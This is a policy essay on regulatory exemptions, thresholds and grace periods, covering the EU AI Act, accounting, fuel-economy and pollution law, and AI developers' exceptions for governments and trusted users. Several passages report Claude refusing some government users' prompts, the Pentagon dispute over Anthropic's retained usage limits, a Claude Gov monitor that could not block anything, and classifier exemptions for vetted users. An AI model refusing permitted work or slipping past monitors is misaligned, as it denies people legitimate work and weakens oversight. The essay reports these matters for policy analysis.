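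Run-time computing also weakens thresholds based on training compute. Many models now work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more time. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on a set of visual puzzles. The model solved 75.7% of them at a low-compute setting and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. The amount of training was the same, so a training threshold would have treated the two settings identically.

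The developer of a closed model can limit how long it works on a question, but users of an open model can decide that for themselves. A developer might test an open model at an ordinary setting and find it safely below a dangerous level, but a well-funded user could run it for much longer and might push it past that level. A threshold for training compute can still identify the companies most likely to build dangerous models, but it doesn't measure the most a given model could do.

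### Companies that stayed small

US accounting law shows how companies respond to a threshold over several years. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess its controls against accounting errors and fraud, and an outside auditor to check those controls. Larger companies had to comply from late 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave companies more time if their public float, the value of shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million.

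Some companies then avoided growing so that they could keep the exemption. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that companies with a reason to stay under the line invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders than similar companies without one. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, all of which can hold down a company's public float.

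Compliance was expensive enough to explain this. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies valued just above and just below $75 million. It used their values from 2002, before the SEC tied the requirement to that threshold, because companies could later adjust their size to avoid the rule. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees for companies near the threshold. It also made their reported earnings more conservative, as Congress intended, but on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. That supports the case for exempting them, although a company's share price doesn't reflect any benefit to investors in other companies from greater trust in the market.

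The SEC repeatedly moved the deadline for small companies' outside audits, from April 2005 to June 2010, and in July 2010 Congress made the exemption permanent. In 2020 the SEC extended it to many companies with revenues below $100 million, even if their public float was above the original line. Exempt companies still had to assess their own controls. A 2013 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that exempt companies generally corrected past accounts more often than companies with outside audits. Small companies may make more mistakes anyway, so the comparison doesn't prove that audits would have prevented them.

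AI developers probably have less reason to hold down their revenue. An audit bill of several hundred thousand dollars matters to a company worth $75 million, but writing a safety framework would cost a company with $500 million in sales much less than giving up growth. The EU's computing thresholds offer a better opportunity to avoid regulation, because distillation and run-time computing may let a developer stay below them without making its product much worse.

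### Cars that became trucks

Car makers had such an opportunity under US fuel-economy rules. In 1975 Congress required manufacturers to meet an average fuel economy standard for their new cars, which rose to 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985. Officials set a separate, easier standard for light trucks, which farmers and builders used for work. That standard was 20.7 miles per gallon from 1996 to 2004.

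A vehicle that got 24 miles per gallon would pull a company's car average below the standard. If it counted as a truck, it would raise the truck average, and the company could sell more vehicles that used even more fuel. Manufacturers developed minivans and sport utility vehicles that families used as cars but that met the legal definition of a truck. Chrysler's 2001 design, which Yew and colleagues cite, was a late and unusually small example. The heaviest vehicles, above 8,500 pounds when fully loaded, were exempt from the standards for many years.

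Light trucks were about a fifth of new vehicles in 1975, about half by 2004 and more than 60% by the early 2020s. Some of this growth came about because fuel was often cheap and many buyers liked the higher seats and extra space. But the easier standard let manufacturers meet that demand at lower cost, and a category Congress had intended for work vehicles came to include most of the market.

Officials narrowed the truck category for the 2011 model year by moving about 1.4 million two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles into the car fleet. Many similar vehicles still counted as trucks if they had four-wheel drive and enough ground clearance. Two versions of the same model could therefore face different standards, which gave manufacturers a reason to sell the version that used more fuel.

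Courts can sometimes disregard a physical feature that was added to avoid a rule. Trucks imported into the United States faced a 25% tariff, compared with 2.5% for passenger vehicles, so Ford shipped Transit Connect vans from Turkey with rear seats and removed the seats after the vans cleared customs. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the vans were cargo vehicles when they were imported, and in 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims. The court had grounds to disregard the seats because the tariff depended partly on how people would use a vehicle. A law that depends only on a count of computing operations would give a court fewer grounds to look beyond that count.

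## Exemptions for governments, the military and trusted customers

A developer or a law may exempt some users by letting them do more with a model than the public can, or by checking them less closely. Rules written for everyone can hinder legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the agency's access. But the users with the best claim to an exemption often have the power to do great harm, and many work in secret.

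### Military uses under the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers any type of organization, including private contractors. Recital 24 explains that the EU's treaties leave national security to member countries, and that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force.

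The military exclusion is hard to apply because many systems have both civilian and military uses. Suppose a company makes software that recognizes vehicles in drone images. If it sells the software only to armies, the act doesn't apply. If it also sells to police forces, it must meet the act's requirements, although the act still doesn't restrict an army's use of the same product. If an army lends its drones to the police, the act covers that use, and the police must make sure the software complies. The same software can therefore be covered by the act for one use and excluded for another.

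Nobody has to tell a regulator when they rely on the AI Act's national security exclusion. The act covers police work, with some allowance for emergencies, but it doesn't define national security, so an interior ministry could describe the surveillance of protesters as a security matter instead. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments can't escape EU privacy law just by invoking national security, in a case about data that private telephone companies had to keep. The AI Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", which may make that ruling harder to use against a government that hires a private company.

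*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) describes the act as excluding defence entirely. This is true of systems used only for defence, but the wording doesn't mention general-purpose models. A developer that sells such a model to the public still has to test and document it, even if an army is one of its customers.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. Countries also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions.

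Countries must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a country can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. It must publicly declare its choice, so other countries can see if it has picked the second, lighter option.

### Submarine fuel and nuclear inspectors

The military exemption from nuclear inspections has more conditions. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material. The treaty doesn't ban nuclear-powered submarines, so paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, lets a country withdraw fuel from inspection while using it for a military purpose other than explosives.

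The country must first inform the IAEA and declare that it will not use the material in weapons. The two sides then agree, as far as possible, on when inspections will stop, and the country must keep the agency informed of the total amount and composition of the uninspected material. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. However, the IAEA can't approve or reject the military activity or demand classified information about it.

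The model agreement dates from the early 1970s, but no country had completed such an arrangement by September 2021, when Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS pact. Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the 1980s but dropped the plan. Under AUKUS, Australia is to receive submarines fueled with weapons-grade uranium. Outside analysts estimate that one such reactor holds hundreds of kilograms of fuel, and the IAEA considers that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 could be enough for a bomb.

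Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it is to receive the reactors as sealed units. Its promises make diversion unlikely, but the terms of the arrangement it began negotiating with the IAEA in 2023 could become a model for countries that offer less reassurance. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to build naval reactors, and Brazil has opened talks on fuel for its own submarine. An exemption can look harmless for fifty years because nobody has used it, and the first user then has a large influence on how it is interpreted.

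Article 2(3) has none of paragraph 14's conditions. A clause like paragraph 14 for AI could require a defence ministry to tell a regulator which models it had withdrawn from the ordinary rules, but not what it did with them. This would be harder to enforce than paragraph 14 because a ministry can keep one copy of a model under civilian rules and another outside them, whereas the same uranium can't be in both a submarine and a power station.

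### Waivers for US federal agencies

The US government relies on waivers for most civilian uses of AI by its own agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets policy for federal agencies. Its 2025 policy *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as memorandum M-25-21, requires them to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The National Law Review describes this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or other interests. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop or pause the use of any system that doesn't comply, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

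An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. For example, an agency investigating fraud might argue that telling suspects about its software would help them hide evidence. The memorandum's 2024 predecessor, M-24-10, had the same test. It also let agencies ask OMB for up to an extra year to comply, though they didn't need outside approval for a waiver.

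That arrangement gives chief AI officers conflicting jobs. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes them as "change agents and AI advocates", but they must also reduce the risks of high-impact systems. An officer who has spent a year persuading staff to adopt a system may be reluctant to conclude that it can't meet the rules.

Public disclosure provides some check on waivers. Hunton reports that agencies must publish their waivers with a justification, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to include information about waivers in their annual reporting. Agencies can also set stricter standards for themselves. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

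The number of waivers an agency declares is a poor measure of how often it departs from the practices. An agency with no waivers may have followed every practice, or it may have been lenient in deciding which systems are high-impact, since other systems don't need waivers. The memorandum also relaxes the practices for small, temporary pilots. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, found that most uses in the 2025 inventories were still in pilots or earlier stages, and that agencies varied substantially in how they disclosed high-impact uses. Reported uses rose across the government, and a Brookings Institution researcher told the site that better reporting and new uses had probably both contributed, along with NASA, whose count rose by roughly 2,260% to 425. The memoranda exclude national security systems, so the inventories contain little information about military or intelligence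 work.

### What Anthropic allowed the military to do

AI companies make their own exceptions for governments. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to adapt its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges that the contract and safeguards will adequately limit the harm. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes one such exception, which lets selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* notes that the policy's clause on government customers gives the public no way to learn which exceptions the company has granted.

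Litigation later revealed some of them. By January 2026, the policy for the Defense Department also permitted offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two limits. Claude Gov, its version for national security users, had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The company also couldn't see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the department had it. The military was therefore exempt from most of the outside monitoring that ordinary customers face, as well as from many of the usage rules.

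### The dispute with the Defense Department

In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

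Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier could have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic was in effect offering a waiver, but Michael saw it as a demand for a role in approving operations. Thayer (2026) supports the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

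Both sides had a point, because a developer knows more than its customer about where a model fails, and an elected government has a better claim to decide which military risks to accept. The phrase "all lawful uses" offers less protection than it seems to, because AI laws often leave the military out. The EU AI Act excludes it, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The department's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgment over the use of force, but it lets a senior official waive some reviews when the military need is urgent, and the government can rewrite it.

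On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

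Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The California court ruled for the company on August 27. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and noted that officials had kept negotiating even after designating it a security risk. The court also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The California court had emphasized that Anthropic could not interfere with a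 model it had already delivered. Both findings can be true, because a company can train a model to refuse certain requests and have no control over it after delivery.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree to do so. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month. A win may come too late to restore Anthropic's business with the department, since Constantin reports that the department had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September.

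The dispute shows how hard it is for a company to limit an exemption for a powerful customer. The department could punish Anthropic and buy from its competitors, and Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers never raised such concerns. If only companies set the limits, the customer can look for a supplier that sets fewer.

### Trusted access to dangerous capabilities

Companies also relax their safeguards for some private customers. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations, to block help with biological and chemical weapons. These can also block a scientist who is developing a vaccine. Anthropic therefore includes "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" among its protections. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic had to show that other controls would give equivalent assurance before it relaxed safeguards for trusted users.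 The policy suggested a combination of vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and plans for responding to incidents. In its current policy, Anthropic says less about these users but promises that the protections as a whole will stay at least as robust.

OpenAI's program for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need more permissive models can apply to a smaller program. Members must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibit stealing data, deploying malware and testing systems without permission. OpenAI still monitors for misuse and has said it may restrict its most permissive models where it can't see how customers use them. This is stricter than the arrangement for Claude Gov, whose developer couldn't see the prompts at all.

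The main argument for these programs is that they give defenders a head start. A model that is good at finding flaws in widely used software can help people repair those flaws or exploit them. If defenders get the model several months before attackers have anything comparable, they can fix many of the flaws first. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes the goal as reducing misuse while helping legitimate defenders, and reports that the company has worked with European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure since May. Anthropic used the same reasoning in April, when it introduced its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, an initiative for defensive security work.

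A head start helps only if defenders use it. A large software company may repair a flaw within days, but a hospital may keep running the old version for years, and an attacker can study the repair to find the flaw. The argument for a head start is even weaker in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than updating software.

The size of a program also matters. Suppose a company admits 20,000 people and, despite very good vetting, one in 2,000 intends harm. Ten dangerous people would then have the less restricted model. With 500 members there would probably be none, but the company would have to turn away many volunteers who maintain important software and may need the help most. Monitoring can make a larger program safer because the company doesn't have to rely entirely on its first judgment of each member, and even an honest member can lose a password or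 employ someone less honest.

Vetting users also does not show how the model will behave. The UK AI Security Institute was about as trustworthy as a user could be, but models it tested without their misuse filters still attacked real people.

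## Grace periods and exemptions for existing systems

Some exceptions depend on timing rather than on who uses a model. Lawmakers can delay a rule, delay only its penalties, or exempt systems already on the market. These measures have different effects, though people often call all three "grace periods".

Suppose a law requires companies to test hiring software for bias. If the law takes effect a year after it passes, a company can legally sell untested software during that year. If it takes effect immediately but the regulator issues no fines for the first year, the company must already test its software, and a cautious customer could refuse to buy untested software. If the law exempts software that was already on sale, the company may never have to test it. The delayed start and the year without fines are grace periods, while the exemption for existing software is called grandfathering.

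### The EU's timetable

The EU AI Act contains all three. The Digital Omnibus (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) took effect six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The table shows what it changed.

| What starts | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
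| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

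The Omnibus left some dates unchanged, and the National Law Review warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. The Commission could not fine them for the first year because the act delayed Article 101, which provides for those fines (amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

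Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, qualifies for this grace period, but OpenAI's gpt-oss, released three days after the cutoff, does not. The Commission's guidelines also excuse developers of older models from retraining them where that is impossible, and from reporting training data they can no longer trace, as long as they explain the gap. These allowances are reasonable because developers can't go back and keep better records. But the two-year grace period may cover most of the time that people use these models.

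### When an older system stays exempt

Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk duties began, unless their design changes significantly afterward. The Omnibus calls this exemption a "grace period", but for most systems it has no end date, which makes it a grandfather clause.

The Omnibus also established that a product model counts as "on the market" once its first unit goes on sale, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. If a company lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterward without additional certification.

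Take two invented companies that sell software for ranking job applicants:

- Company A sells its first copy to a single employer on November 15, 2027, about two weeks before the duties begin. In 2029 it sells the same version to 400 more employers. All 401 copies are exempt.
- Company B starts selling in January 2027. In March 2028 it replaces the part that reads résumés with a new model that also scores video interviews. This is almost certainly a significant change, so Company B must now meet all the high-risk requirements, including a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system has to pass.

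Company B's software has been on the market longer and may be better, but only Company A keeps its exemption. Company A also has a reason to leave its software unchanged, even if it learns how to make the rankings fairer.

The EU AI Act's outright bans apply to existing systems too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply with the act by August 2, 2030, even if nobody changes them, and the EU's own large databases for borders and migration have until the end of that year.

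"Significant" change is the hardest part to apply. A recital in the original act equates it with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the developer did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An exempt system never had one, so there is no plan to compare the change with. Adding video interviews is an easy case, but retraining the same software every month on new applications is much harder to classify because each update may change it only slightly.

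The Omnibus clarified and expanded this exemption. Originally, a system had to be on the market before August 2, 2026 to qualify. The amended article ties the cutoff to the date when the high-risk duties begin, so hiring software first sold during the 16-month delay can now stay exempt indefinitely. For AI in regulated products, the cutoff appears to have moved by two years, although the duties moved by only one.

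### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on January 22, 2026. It requires companies to tell users when AI produced something, and gives them further duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as medicine and transport. But the Ministry of Science and ICT is generally deferring both fines and investigations for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported that the ministry would investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage.

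The ministry described the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to a critical commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Deferring investigations probably matters more than deferring fines, which the act caps at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A regulator that investigates without fining can still learn which duties companies find difficult and which they ignore. If it does neither, it depends on companies to come forward.

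조 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online inquiries by September, 212 of them about transparency duties. Companies remained unsure how to label AI output and which systems counted as high-impact. This uncertainty supports the decision not to fine them immediately, but eight months of extra time had not resolved it.

The government has begun revising its guidelines on high-impact AI. Seoul Shinmun, a daily newspaper, reported in September that officials aimed to publish them in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest. The grace period's promised minimum of one year ends on January 22, 2027, so fines could start before companies have the revised guidelines, unless the ministry extends the grace period.

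### Colorado's moving deadline

Colorado postponed its AI law, then eliminated it before it took effect. The Colorado AI Act regulated AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. The act was supposed to take effect in February 2026. Legislators then moved the date to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

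On May 14, 2026, less than seven weeks before the new date, Polis signed a narrower replacement. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the 2024 act will therefore never take effect and that the replacement drops several of its key requirements. Companies that prepared early for the original act spent money on requirements that never took effect, and would have lost nothing by ignoring it.

The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but that date has been in some doubt. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original act in April, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could delay the replacement. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that enforcement was suspended during the lawsuit. But on November 20, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave January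 1 as the deadline.

Businesses have again asked for more time. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the state's attorney general that duties under the detailed rules should start at least twelve months after he publishes the final version. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw objects that this promise doesn't bind future decisions or define an egregious violation.

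The objection is fair, and consumers could make it too, because they can't tell which violations the state will tolerate or for how long. One of the Chamber's fallback proposals would give them more certainty by staggering the dates, starting with the duties that matter most, such as meaningful human review of a decision.

### A company's promise to act "promptly"

AI companies face a similar problem when a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, from May 2025, a model that crossed a capability threshold had to move from the second level of safeguards to the third, called ASL-3. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place immediately, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could.

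The policy then set out three steps:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, could approve faster or simpler measures that gave "the same level of assurance". For example, the company could block some responses, switch to a weaker model for some subjects, or move the model's weights to an isolated network.
2. If such measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
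3. In the meantime, Anthropic would not train an equally capable or more capable model until it met the ASL-3 security standard.

This is better designed than most legal grace periods because the company got more time to build the required safeguards but was not supposed to accept more risk in the meantime. By contrast, companies don't have to put any substitute safeguards in place during the EU's delay.

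The clause's weakness is that it left every decision to Anthropic. It didn't define "promptly" as a number of days, whereas the company's current policy sets a 30-day limit for publishing some analyses of internal models. The chief executive judged whether a substitute was good enough and had to share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, but the policy didn't require their approval or a public announcement. Anthropic also predicted that the stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary". It didn't need the clause for Claude Opus 4, which it released later that month with ASL-3 safeguards already in place.

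### Arguments for and against more time

The best argument for the EU's delay is that companies could not yet know what compliance involved. The high-risk duties are broad, and technical standards are supposed to turn them into specific tests and procedures. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organizations to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many countries were also late to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Omnibus cites both delays and concludes that keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason.

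Early compliance can also be wasted if the rules change. The Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of the main regime and into a separate law on machine safety. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient generally doesn't count. A manufacturer that had prepared its factory robots for the AI Act may have done some of that work unnecessarily.

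A rule can also have some effect before it starts. Economists who studied American power plants from 1938 to 1994 found that strict air pollution rules in 1970 reduced productivity only at plants that had opened before 1963. Congress passed a weaker law in 1963, which signaled that more regulation was coming, and utilities seem to have designed and located later plants with this in mind. But such notice only works if companies believe the rule will take effect.

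Europe has given companies some reason to doubt its deadlines. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesperson replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." In November the Commission proposed a delay. The standards were late, so the reversal doesn't prove that lobbying worked. But a company that had believed the spokesperson and prepared for August 2026 was worse off than a competitor that had counted on a delay, and both will remember this as the December 2027 deadline approaches.

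Delaying a rule also hurts the people it is supposed to protect. A job applicant rejected by biased hiring software in 2027 has fewer protections than the original act promised. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the postponement and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency.

A deadline can also cause a rush of sales before it takes effect. In 2006, American trucking companies bought heavy trucks early to avoid models built to stricter 2007 emission standards. They bought about 284,000 of the largest trucks that year and about 151,000 the next, although a slowing economy explains part of the fall. AI sellers have an even stronger incentive under Article 111, because one early sale can exempt every later copy of the same design. It's too soon to know how many companies will do this.

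The Commission originally proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, but no later than the dates now in the law. Parliament and the member countries chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier to plan for and don't reward anyone for slowing down the standards, which matters because industry experts help write them. But if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same pressure to postpone.

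### Power plants that outlived the rule

The best-measured example of grandfathering comes from American air pollution law. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission standards for new power plants but not for existing ones, and in 1977 Congress added a permit program called New Source Review. Legislators expected cleaner plants to replace the old ones eventually. States could still regulate the old plants, but many set weak limits.

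The exemption gave owners a reason to keep old plants running. Suppose an old plant produces a unit of electricity for $40, and a new plant could do it for $38, including the cost of construction. The owner will build the new plant. If the law requires pollution controls only on new plants, and the controls add $6 per unit, the new plant's cost rises to $44 and the owner keeps the old one. If both plants needed the controls, the old plant would cost $46 per unit and the new one $44, so the owner would build the new plant.

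In *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, a 2016 essay in The Regulatory Review, Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke argue that this exemption did grave and lasting harm to public health. Potts reported in a 2007 law article that only about a quarter of power plants had fully updated their pollution controls. More than three decades after Congress passed the act, more than 60% were still wholly exempt from many of its requirements.

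Economists have tried to separate the effect of the exemption from other reasons to keep an old plant, such as cheap fuel. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) studied 44 electric utilities from 1969 to 1983 and estimated that the unequal rules raised the average age of their equipment by about three years, or roughly 25%. But they did not find that the older equipment significantly increased total emissions.

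Heutel (2011) modeled how boiler owners decide each year whether to keep a boiler, scrap it or clean it up, and fitted the model to data from fossil-fuel plants. The model could simulate policies that Congress never tried. In the model, a stricter standard for new boilers could temporarily raise pollution because owners would put off replacing old ones.

Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025), in *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler*, had better data on what old boilers would have faced without the exemption. They collected each state's sulfur dioxide limits, which let them distinguish the federal exemption from varying state rules. They found that the difference in federal treatment made exempt boilers less likely to retire. Revesz, a coauthor, had already campaigned against grandfathering, but the result agrees with the earlier estimate by Nelson and colleagues, who used different data.

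An old plant could lose its exemption if its owner made a "major modification". The law defined a modification as any physical or operational change that increased emissions, but regulators excluded routine maintenance, repair and replacement. Owners therefore had a strong reason to describe large projects as routine. In the late 1980s a Wisconsin utility planned to replace major parts of an aging plant to keep it running for many more years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided this was not routine, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1990.

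The argument continued for decades. In 1999 the government sued several large utilities over projects carried out years earlier without permits. In 2003, under a new president, the EPA tried to let owners replace equipment without a review if the project cost no more than 20% of the value of the whole unit. A court struck down that rule in 2006 because the law Congress had written covered "any physical change". The next year the Supreme Court ruled that regulators could measure an increase in emissions by the year rather than by the hour. A repaired plant may emit no more per hour but still emit more per year because it runs for many more hours.

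Stricter enforcement may also have discouraged owners from investing in their plants. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) found some evidence that plants at risk of losing the exemption spent less on capital improvements after enforcement increased, but no clear effect on their fuel efficiency, operating costs or emissions. There is therefore less evidence that owners let plants become dirtier to avoid a review than that they kept them open longer.

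Some legal scholars doubt that Congress could have regulated every old plant effectively in 1970, so it may have had little choice but to exempt them. In 1990 it found a cheaper way to include them, by capping the total sulfur dioxide that power plants could emit and letting them trade permits. An owner could install controls, switch to cleaner coal or pay someone else to cut emissions. Old plants remained exempt from the standards for new ones, but from 1995 the largest polluters among them needed a permit for every ton they emitted.

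AI systems don't last as long as power plant boilers, so grandfathering should cause less harm in AI than it did in electricity. A company that didn't update its chatbot for five years would lose its customers. The risk is greater for software that customers rarely replace, such as a hospital's triage system, particularly if a new version would need an expensive assessment and the old one would not. The term "significant change" will probably cause the same disputes as "major modification", and AI developers make changes far more often than power companies do.

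### Chemicals already on the market

Grandfathering can last for decades even if a regulator can review the exempted products. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required American manufacturers to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market without review. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome way to reduce that risk.

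That burden of proof was very hard to meet. The EPA generally needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could require a company to test it, and the test was often supposed to provide that evidence. Over almost forty years, the agency required testing for only about 200 of the existing chemicals and restricted five. Its best-known attempt to restrict one was a 1989 ban on most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer. The ban took ten years to prepare, but a court overturned most of it in 1991, partly because the EPA had not shown that it was the least burdensome option.

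The exemption also favored old chemicals over new ones that might have been safer, because only the new ones had to go through EPA review. In 2016 Congress dropped the "least burdensome" test and required the agency to review existing chemicals by priority and on deadlines. In 2024 the EPA banned the last type of asbestos still used in the United States.

An exemption for old AI systems would be less harmful if the regulator could still demand information about them. Otherwise, the regulator may face the EPA's problem of needing evidence of danger before it can request such evidence.

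### The Boeing 737 MAX

Under US aircraft rules, a manufacturer can make a series of modest changes to an aircraft and still rely on its original approval half a century later. When it changes an approved aircraft, it can apply to amend the existing certificate instead of seeking a new one. Parts that it changes significantly generally have to meet current standards, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can accept older standards where the new ones would be impractical or would add little to safety. The FAA approved the original Boeing 737 in 1967, and Boeing used this process for several later generations, including the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017.

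There are good reasons for such a system. Decades of safe flight provide evidence that no laboratory test can match, and pilots make fewer mistakes in a familiar cockpit. Airlines also save money if pilots need little new training. But the system gave Boeing a strong incentive to keep the MAX similar to earlier versions, or at least to make it seem similar.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines in a different position, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and left it out of the pilots' manual. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each aircraft triggered the software. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

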